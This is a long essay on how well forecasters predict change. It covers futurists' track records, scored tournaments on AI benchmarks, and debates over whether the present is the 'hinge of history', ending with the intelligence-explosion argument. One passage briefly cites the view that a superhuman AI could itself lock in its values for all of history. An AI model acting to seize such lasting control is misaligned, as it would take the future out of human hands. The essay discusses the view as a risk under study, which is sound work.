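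The economist John Kay did take omissions into account. Looking back in 1998 at an earlier version of the same forecasts, he argued in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who extended the pace of change from 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and too little in only one large field, electronics. Kay did not count cases, but his judgement fits the growth record. Kahn and Wiener were writing during the fastest growth the world economy has ever had, and growth slowed a few years later. They expected too much partly because they assumed that pace would last. According to Woudhuysen's *Back to the future again*, the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars similarly complained that too many futurologists extend past trends optimistically and too few go back to see how earlier forecasts turned out.

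### Three novelists and Ray Kurzweil

Holden Karnofsky commissioned a similar exercise on writers who were famous for something other than forecasting. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he says he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb Research, a small consultancy, collected 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction and extracted every prediction it could find. Its contractors marked each prediction right, wrong or unclear, and rated how far it departed from what people expected at the time. The table covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and its percentages exclude the unclear ones.

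| Writer | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and look at photographs on their phone screens. He also predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983, and in 1960 that fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from the sea by the end of the century. Heinlein, in Karnofsky's summary, made many outlandish predictions about space travel and was right mainly when he said that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen.

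In all the misses that Karnofsky quotes, the forecasters expected too much change. The correct predictions are more mixed. One of Asimov's best was that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, and Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's also amounted to predicting that progress would not be too exciting. These writers could distinguish some changes that would come soon from others that would not.

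The percentages mean less than they seem to. Clarke's difficult predictions succeeded more often than his others, the opposite of what one would expect. The numbers are small, since Arb could call only 24 of his difficult predictions right or wrong, and the graders already knew what had happened when they judged how surprising each prediction had been. Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as a thoughtful person would at any unfamiliar task. He has a stake in the answer, since he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history and wants to show that such claims deserve consideration. But he publishes the full data and says plainly that Heinlein did badly.

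Other graders have been much harsher. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu gives the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3%, and finds several other well-known futurists too vague or too wrong to do better. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades him. He rated 78% of his own predictions for 2009 entirely correct, but outside graders, whose work Karnofsky summarises, found about as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true. His predictions for 2019, made at the same time, did worse: the graders called 52% of them flatly false, and false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one.

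Futurists, then, mostly expect too much too soon. But people who expect little to change rarely write books about the future, so this doesn't show that everyone else avoids the fallacy. *Futurism's Track Record* gives Muehlhauser's impressions from reading many old predictions and histories of invention. He thinks educated opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become technically possible. In his view, futurists judge possibility much better but are often too optimistic about dates, and nobody is good at predicting social consequences or which products people will buy. He says he would like a systematic survey. If he is right, the fallacy is common among educated people but rare among those whose forecasts researchers later score.

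### Predictions of change and of no change

A better test would include predictions that things would stay the same. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans of that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. If those Americans had tended to expect too little change, their predictions of continuity should have failed more often than their predictions of change. Wise found no significant difference, although the period brought the car, the aeroplane, the radio and the electric factory.

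He found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technology than the technology itself. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular field did not help.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Muehlhauser's impression that futurists are too early may still be right, because researchers can measure how early or late a forecast was only after the event has happened. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the worst cases of expecting too much, such as forecasts of undersea colonies, which no one has built. Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data.

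Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the same group, limited to long-range forecasts, but could learn little from it. Many old forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for instance, forecasters expected a central store of data with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means a few thousand users or a billion. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and few studies compared their results with those of a simple method, such as extending the trend.

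Even numerical forecasts can be ambiguous. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. Muehlhauser counts it among the forecasts precise enough to judge, but its accuracy depends on which cars it meant. New cars averaged about 28 miles per gallon that year, while all cars on the road averaged about 22. Two of his other examples are easier to judge, and both were close but slightly too high. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion.

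### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided most of these problems by writing precise questions and asking for probabilities. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chances of 40 border changes and secessions. The researchers left out places such as Iceland, where change was hardly conceivable.

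The forecasters were asked 42 questions about nuclear weapons, and over 25 years the answer to five of them turned out to be yes. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, and some of these countries were the subject of more than one question. Nine of the 40 borders or territories in the study changed, including those between Russia and Ukraine and between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

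The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders. Non-specialists overestimated nuclear spread more than specialists did. The underestimate for borders appeared at every time horizon, but it was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts. The answer sheet may explain some of that underestimate. It allowed only steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told people to write zero for any chance closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. This probably pulled the averages down, which makes the overestimate for nuclear weapons more striking and the underestimate for borders less so.

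One of their mistakes does resemble the psychological findings about growth. If the chance of an event is f in each five-year period, and stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the risk is steady, a 20% chance of a border change in five years compounds to about 67% over 25 years. Forecasters who started at 10% or more mostly raised their later estimates by less than compounding implies, and specialists in nuclear weapons came closest. People make the same mistake in exponential growth bias. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller increases are an error only if the risk is steady, since a border dispute might calm down after its first few years.

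Each forecast's score was the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists also easily beat a rule that always predicts no change. On borders, there was no real difference between the specialists, who averaged 0.097, and the others, who averaged 0.092.

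These are surprisingly good results for forecasts that took about a minute per country. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports how well people distinguished countries that would change from those that would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead. The follow-up suggests that the questions were easy, the forecasters were unusually gifted, or, most likely, both. Tetlock and his co-authors had chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. Their study shows that people can foresee some things 25 years ahead, but it couldn't test how well they foresee changes that nobody has thought to ask about.

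### Growth, leisure, space and solar power

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes criticized people who thought the great economic progress of the nineteenth century was over, but he overestimated how much working hours would fall. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which implies annual growth of 1.4% to 2.1%. By Maddison's figures, average income had already grown about 4.4-fold in Britain and fivefold in the United States by 2008, 22 years before the end of the forecast period. Keynes also thought that people this rich would work about fifteen hours a week. Full-time workers in Britain still work around 37 hours, down from about 47 when he wrote.

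Keynes got the growth right by assuming that a familiar rate would continue, as the finance ministry in the first section did. He got working hours wrong because he assumed that people would feel they had enough. They took some of the gain as leisure but spent much more of it on bigger houses, better medicine and goods that did not exist in 1930. We would expect this from Wise's finding, since working hours depend on what people do with their wealth.

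Forecasts of space travel failed because they assumed a short burst of progress would continue. In August 1969, a month after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan for landing people on Mars in 1982. The United States had gone from its first manned flight to the Moon in only eight years. Nobody has gone to Mars, and the causes that had driven the programme were already weakening when he spoke.

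The International Energy Agency greatly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency had projected growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth up to 2016 was over 40%. The agency says its scenarios show what would follow from given policies and are not forecasts, which is a partial defence. But it kept projecting roughly level annual sales of new panels while sales rose, and it underestimated how far rising production would cut their price.

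Many people sum up this mixed record with Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future in California. The law is that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It fits the factory motors in the previous section, which disappointed owners around 1900 and transformed manufacturing in the 1920s. But the agency underestimated solar power in the short run, Kurzweil overestimated change at ten years and even more at twenty, and the 1950s enthusiasts for nuclear power have now been wrong for seventy years. The law also doesn't define how long the short run lasts, so a believer can treat any disappointment as temporary. It is a useful reminder that early results can mislead, but nobody has shown that it holds more often than not.

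People between about 1900 and 1970 seem to have expected more radical change than people do now. After the First World War, serious politicians discussed abolishing war, and in 1928 many of their governments signed a treaty renouncing it. Keynes and Bertrand Russell wrote about a world in which people would hardly need to work. Before 1914, Winston Churchill worked hard to move the Royal Navy from coal to oil because he thought about where the technology was going. Today, many educated people think it is naive to expect drastic change.

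The most likely reason is that people judge by what they have lived through. An American who turned fifty in 1945 had seen two world wars, the collapse of old empires, the spread of the car and the radio, and the atomic bomb. One who turns fifty this year has seen less upheaval in daily life. This contrast rests on impressions, though, and it is easy to pick examples that support it. Many serious people now predict extreme changes from AI or the climate, and most people in 1930 probably didn't think like Keynes.

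If people do base their expectations on recent experience, they should overestimate future change most just after a period of rapid change. Another commenter under *Futurism's Track Record*, summarising Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, says that predictions from around 1900 were far more accurate than those from 1950 to 1970, and that forecasters were more often too optimistic than too cautious. That would mean bold mid-century forecasts and today's cautious ones both come from assuming that change will continue at the pace people are used to.

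### Scored forecasts about AI

In the early decades of AI, forecasters expected progress to come much faster than it did. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. Mistakes like this damaged the reputation of AI forecasting, though people also picked these examples in hindsight.

Recent tournaments give better evidence, and on AI they mostly show the opposite error, with forecasters expecting too little progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for professional forecasts of scores on four AI benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU, a broad exam, they expected 57% and the best score was 67.5%. They slightly overestimated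 progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool AI systems.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began that same month. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast dangers to humanity, answering questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They tried to persuade each other for four months, with little success. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

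By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts for them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
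| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the people with the best general forecasting records expected the least. They underestimated MATH scores even though those scores had jumped just as the tournament began. Still, all four results come largely from the same advance in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. The group of AI specialists was also small.

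The same people expected too much from climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists expected 600,000. The machines captured 10,000. A general habit of expecting too little change can't explain these errors.

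Across all the questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters, however, did not beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there were only weak signs that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The questions favoured both rules because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Someone who commits the end-of-history fallacy can therefore have an excellent record over two or three years, when growth of 3% a year looks much like no growth.

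Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100, so it gave little indication of who was right on the long-term questions that divided them. One reason teams gave for expecting advanced AI to take a long time, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, was that earlier forecasters of AI, including Kurzweil, had been wrong. Nobody can yet say whether this caution was wise, because most of the teams' forecasts are for dates that have not arrived.

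The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth round of questions, which covered how AI will affect AI research and what this could mean for leading technology companies. Some experts expect AI to improve AI so quickly that its capabilities grow explosively. When the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to score forecasts of AI's effects as well as of its benchmark results. Wise's findings suggest that the effects will be harder to predict.

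Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of change. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. They predicted that by the middle of 2025 a coding agent would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but the best actual score was about 75%. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for the first year. They found that most of their descriptions of events had been about right, but that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months. They were grading themselves, and on only one year, but anyone can check their numerical predictions.

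## Whether we should doubt that our own time is special

The writer Tom Standage defines chronocentrism as "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history". The economist Marc Bellemare quotes this definition in *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*, and thinks this unfounded belief leads to bad policy. For example, a government that believed the world had crossed a fatal threshold at seven billion people might limit how many children people could have.

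A person can commit both chronocentrism and the end-of-history fallacy, although the two errors seem to be opposites. Someone may think that all the great changes led up to their own time and will now stop. Bellemare saw the 2013 personality study this way because its participants seemed to treat the present as the moment when they had finally become themselves.

People often use chronocentrism to argue against anyone who expects large changes soon:

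1. People in many generations have believed that they were living at a turning point.
2. Nearly all of them were wrong.
3. Our reasons for believing it are no better than theirs.
4. So we are probably wrong too.

It is easy to find people in the past who believed their own time was special. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states at once, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages". But we can't judge from such examples how common the belief was, because people who thought they lived in ordinary times had little reason to write that down.

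Whether these people were wrong depends on exactly what they believed. Li Si was right that the moment mattered, since Qin unified China in 221 BC and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912. But he was wrong that the chance would never return, because Qin soon fell and the Han dynasty reunited the country. Someone in Manchester in 1820 who thought the world was changing as never before was also right. Many generations can live through great changes, but only one can be the most important of all, so nearly everyone who claims that about their own generation must be mistaken.

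The claim that our reasons for thinking our time is special are no better than earlier people's is the hardest to defend in general, because it requires examining those reasons. Someone in August 1945 who didn't examine them could have used the same argument to deny that nuclear weapons had changed anything.

### MacAskill's definition of influence

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill describes two views that could support Parfit's claim. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord thought that people had gained the power to destroy themselves before they had the wisdom to handle it, and that the danger would pass if humanity got through the next few centuries. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the first AI far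 more capable than humans could let whoever controlled it, or the AI itself, lock in their values for the rest of history.

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the sum of the values of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. He chose this definition to work out whether people who care about the distant future should give their money away now or save it for their successors. $1,000 invested at 5% a year above inflation grows to about $17 million in 200 years, so giving now is better only if today's opportunities are good enough to outweigh that growth.

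Under this definition, a person can live at a decisive moment without having much influence. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have had great influence even if she did nothing.

MacAskill tests the claim that we are among the most influential of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live. He thinks it is quite unlikely.

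### The argument from a low prior

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence. MacAskill sets his using the self-sampling assumption, which holds that a person should reason as if she were a random member of the whole population. Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing about her sense of humour should put her chance of being among the hundred funniest at about 1 in 54,000. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may follow, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

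Good evidence can overcome a low prior, but to raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the evidence must be about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill notes that this ratio is about three for a clinical trial that just meets the usual standard of statistical significance. Bostrom's and Ord's arguments are informal, and few outsiders had examined them closely when MacAskill wrote.

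People are sometimes right to believe very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet a player who deals the cards can trust what she sees. But if they come out in perfect order, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks we should be just as suspicious of the conclusion that we live at the hinge of history, because a mistake in our reasoning would better explain why we reached it. We could make such a mistake because events around us are more vivid than those of the past or future, or because people who want more action against extinction, as he does, have a motive to conclude that the danger is large.

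### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill also makes an argument that does not depend on priors. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms and that women mattered less than men. He knew nothing about most threats to human survival, and could have done nothing about an asteroid even if he had seen one coming. He would have done more good by leaving his money to people alive today. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970. Scientists did not work out the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s, and few philosophers studied the ethics of creating future people before Parfit's 1984 book.

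If knowledge keeps growing, our successors should be able to do more good than we can with the same resources. MacAskill accepts that learning will eventually slow, and that the drawbacks of waiting will then outweigh the benefits.

MacAskill also gives the best arguments for thinking that our time is special. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single person or group can reach almost everyone, which would be impossible in a civilisation spread over many stars. Technology is also advancing unusually fast. If a few inventions will decide the future, people are more likely to come across one of them while they are inventing quickly. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but that we have no strong reason to think they are alive now.

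### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

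The mismatch disappears if the claim says only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of early extinction. But then the prior changes too. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to be born, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to work out 1/N for each possible future and average the results:

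prior = E(1/N), not 1/E(N)

where E means the average weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. However many trillions might live in the other futures, the prior can't fall below that. It is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

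Most of the remaining improbability comes from picking a million people out of the billions alive today, not from when they live. If we count generations instead, a 10% chance that ours is the last gives at least a 10% chance that it is the most influential from now on, since there would be no others. Being the most influential in this sense would mean little, because a doomed generation might be unable to do anything about the danger. Still, it shows that the prior is tiny only if we are almost certain that humanity has a long future.

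Mogensen finds several faults in the argument from growing knowledge. It requires people today to be more influential than everyone before them, which MacAskill's own rule makes improbable. It is also unclear whose beliefs count when judging how much good a person could do at a given time. MacAskill says we should use our own probabilities, but by those, a European in 1600 may have had excellent opportunities that he failed to recognise. To fix this, Mogensen suggests asking how much good people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, given what they believed at the time.

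He thinks the distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count a lasting change in public values as direct spending. If investment means using resources to benefit the distant future, then everything MacAskill wants people to do is investment, and there is no choice to make between giving now and giving later.

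Even if the distinction were clear, the trend MacAskill describes would not establish whether to spend or invest. Suppose a coin did one unit of good in 1600 whether it was spent directly or invested, and does ten today either way. Direct spending has become ten times as effective, but someone deciding today still has no reason to prefer investing. MacAskill would have to show that the advantage of investing over spending will last, but he compares only the effectiveness of direct spending at different times.

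Mogensen thinks both sides first need to say more clearly what they mean. His objections are strong enough that MacAskill's paper can't justify near-certainty that we don't live at the hinge of history, though Mogensen doesn't claim that we do.

### DeBoer and Alexander on ordinary times

A simpler version of the low prior has reached a wider audience. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, DeBoer names it after the astronomical principle that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe. He takes the historian Yuval Noah Harari to believe that the most important period in history falls within Harari's own lifetime, and asks how likely that is if humanity lasts 300,000 years in all and Harari lives for 100 of them. DeBoer puts those 100 years at about 0.33% of the total, though the correct figure is 0.033%. He thinks people should be extremely sceptical of claims that civilisation is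 about to be transformed, especially since everyone is inclined to overrate their own time.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that the right figure depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over the years, so a person's chance of living through the largest really is about 0.03%. Great playwrights are spread across all the people who have ever lived, about 7% of whom are alive now. Great inventions come with technological and economic progress, much of which is recent.

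To measure that progress, Alexander notes that world output has roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime, from about $40 trillion to about $120 trillion a year. If every doubling of output counts equally, he says, this is about 20% of all progress so far. Using a measure of productivity instead, he gets about 15%, which he takes as his estimate of the chance that any one great advance falls within such a lifetime. Since there have been two changes on the largest scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he doubles this to get a 30% chance of another in our lifetimes.

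The 20% looks too high. Output has doubled fifteen or sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, and tripling is only 1.6 doublings, or about 10% of the total. Alexander would get 20% only by starting the count after 1500. With 10%, his method gives a 20% chance of another revolution in a lifetime. Two past revolutions are too few to make either figure reliable, but even a 20% chance is about 600 times as high as deBoer's corrected figure.

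DeBoer and Alexander start from different information. DeBoer's figure would suit someone who knew only that she lived at some point in those 300,000 years, but we know much more than that. Fewer than a billion people were alive in all but about 220 of the last 250,000 years. A randomly chosen year therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of having a billion people in it, but that is no reason to doubt that more than eight billion are alive now. Alexander compares this to being born in Los Angeles, which has a prior probability of about 0.05%, a number that someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should no longer rely on.

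We should ask how often great changes happen when billions of people are alive, millions of them do research, and output grows by about 3% a year. Those conditions have existed for less than a century, so we can't answer precisely from the historical record. Even so, we can't treat the present like a random year of the Stone Age, when almost nobody could have invented a technology that changed the world within a lifetime.

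DeBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that, by Alexander's method, people in the 1810s, 1860s and 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times extraordinary. That is true, and they were right to expect great changes. The objection is a reason to doubt that our time is unique, but not to doubt that it will bring another large change.

His stronger objection is that progress has slowed. In the United States in the 1910s, about 15% of children died in their first year and about one household in ten had a telephone. By 1960, 2.6% of infants died and nine households in ten had one. From 1960 to 2010, infant mortality fell only to 0.6%, and the typical home gained better versions of things it already had. As deBoer argues, this is evidence against a future of ever faster growth, but the comparison covers only one rich country. Someone from a Chinese village in 1960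 would have found the China of 2010 almost unrecognisable. Progress has also slowed only relative to the fastest century on record, and growth since 1970 has still been far faster than at any time before the industrial revolution.

In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's 2026 offer to bet Alexander that the economy would stay basically "normal" through February 2029. *zeshen's shortform*, on LessWrong, lists the terms. For deBoer to win, among other things, American unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and inflation-adjusted output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. Productivity may not grow by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years. No official category of occupations may lose half its jobs, a term zeshen would not bet on because some categories are so small.

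The bet is very useful in that anyone can check who won, but it allows for a lot of change. Productivity could grow by 6% a year, nearly three times its long-run average, without making deBoer lose. If he wins, he will have shown that no upheaval came within three years, but a very large change could still come in the following thirty.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky has argued that there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Many people feel that such a wild claim needs unusually good arguments. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky compares this reaction to how people respond when a founder says her company will be the next Google. Almost no company is, so she has to explain what makes hers different. He calls this a reasonable first reaction but ultimately disagrees with it. He thinks this century looks unusual even before anyone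 examines the details of AI, and that careful estimates can be credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork.

If humanity's future is about as long as its past, a random century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. But Karnofsky points out that anyone who expects such a long future must also think we live near its beginning. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, then each of those hundred centuries has, on average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it happens.

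MacAskill's paper leads to the same figure. He says that unusually fast growth can hardly last more than 10,000 years, so someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of such growth should give at least 10% to the present 10,000 years. Dividing that 10% equally among a hundred centuries again gives 1 in 1,000 for each. So the two men differ less about the starting point than their conclusions suggest.

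To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, Karnofsky still needs evidence nearly 200 times as likely if his claim is true as if it is false. That is a lot, but it is tens of thousands of times less than the factor of ten million in MacAskill's example. Karnofsky adds that people have been trying to build AI only since about 1956. Thousands of years of failure would make success in the next few decades look unlikely, but several decades of failure are much weaker evidence. A report for Open Philanthropy, using little more than the length of the effort and the resources put into it, estimated a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. Someone could accept that estimate and still doubt that such AI would make this the most important century.

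Karnofsky also warns against any rule that would lead the people who really do live in the most important century to deny it. Always denying it would be right in every century except the most important one, when a mistake would do the most harm. His warning applies to people who refuse to look at the evidence, but not to MacAskill, who said how much evidence would change his mind.

### MacAskill's change of mind

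MacAskill has since changed his mind about much of this, partly because he thinks the inside view did better on the four cases in the first section: the pandemic, vaccines, solar power and AI. In the same 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that some people who reasoned this way had bet their own money and earned far higher returns than the market. He also argued that companies are raising their spending on AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which they can do only once. He therefore expects unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years, making them "a special time".

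Four successes are modest evidence, even taken at face value. If a reliable method would get all four right, and a worthless one would have an even chance on each, the successes favour reliability by 16 to 1. The true figure must be lower. MacAskill kept no formal record and named only successes, and investors who lost money on their inside views are less likely to talk about it. The pandemic, solar power and AI are also similar cases, in which the people who did well took a steep growth curve seriously. Knowing the causes at work did not help the specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who expected machines to capture sixty times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as the machines actually did.

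Superforecasters disagree, as MacAskill acknowledges. Their view should carry some weight, though less on AI than on other subjects, because they badly underestimated AI progress in that same tournament.

His comparison somewhat supports extending a steep, well-measured trend for a few more years, even when the result looks strange. The scored AI forecasts support this too, with better records. But none of his four cases compared how much good a person can do now with how much someone could do in 2300, so they can't show that we live at the hinge of history.

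### Rapid change and unusual influence

Fast change and unusual influence need not go together. In the first millennium, world output hardly grew, but Christianity spread across Europe and Islam began, and both still guide billions of people. MacAskill allows that the founding of the world religions may have been an especially influential time. He also argues that rapid change can reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future, because it ruins their plans. If a New Yorker had left a fortune in 1900 to care for the city's working horses, most of the horses would have been gone within a generation.

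The low prior applies only to claims about how our time ranks against others. Suppose each of the next twenty centuries brings as much change as the past century did. Only one can be the most influential, so the average chance for each is 5%, but all twenty will be centuries of rapid change. Doubting that we are the most influential people in history is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect the world of 2100 to resemble today's.

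DeBoer included Fukuyama in his list of people who think too highly of their own time, but he also expects large changes. In arguing against Fukuyama, he pointed out that people in ancient economies could hardly have imagined life without slavery, and that medieval Europeans thought God had ordained the feudal order. He suggested that by the year 3000 superintelligent AI might run much of what markets organise now. In his reply to Alexander, he said he had no doubt that gene editing would transform many parts of human life within a hundred years.

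If Fukuyama was wrong, he belongs on that list, because he claimed that his generation had seen the end of large political change, which would make it very unusual. People who expect technology and the economy to settle down are making a similar claim about their own time. If our time is ordinary by the standards of the last two centuries, we should expect the world to change greatly within a lifetime.

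## What the fallacy means for expectations about transformative AI

The most detailed argument that the present growth mode could end concerns AI that does research. It assumes that AI systems will be able to do the work of human researchers, that a great increase in research effort would speed up technology, and that shortages of equipment, experiments and permission would not cancel the gain. Someone who accepts all three premises should expect growth to rise far above today's rate. Most published critics reject one of the premises and explain why. But someone who dismisses the conclusion only because nothing like it has happened in their lifetime commits the end-of-history fallacy.

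### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 arriving by 1935. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only a day to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

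Once AI can do research, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a hundred years of technological progress, at the average pace of the last century, to arrive within ten years, unless countries agree to slow down. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, history would take the same course in less time. But they wouldn't, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think the future may resemble a world where technology changes at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

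Their case depends on AI work growing much faster than human research. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025 they estimated that the hardware available for running AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of a given piece of AI work was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as much AI work each year, an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human growth rate.

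An invented example shows how suddenly this could matter. Suppose people do 1,000 units of research a year and AI does one, and that people's output grows by 4% a year while AI's grows 25-fold. After a year the total has grown by about 6%, which would seem unremarkable. It grows by 60% the next year and nearly tenfold the year after. Someone who judged AI by its initial share of research would have had no warning of this growth.

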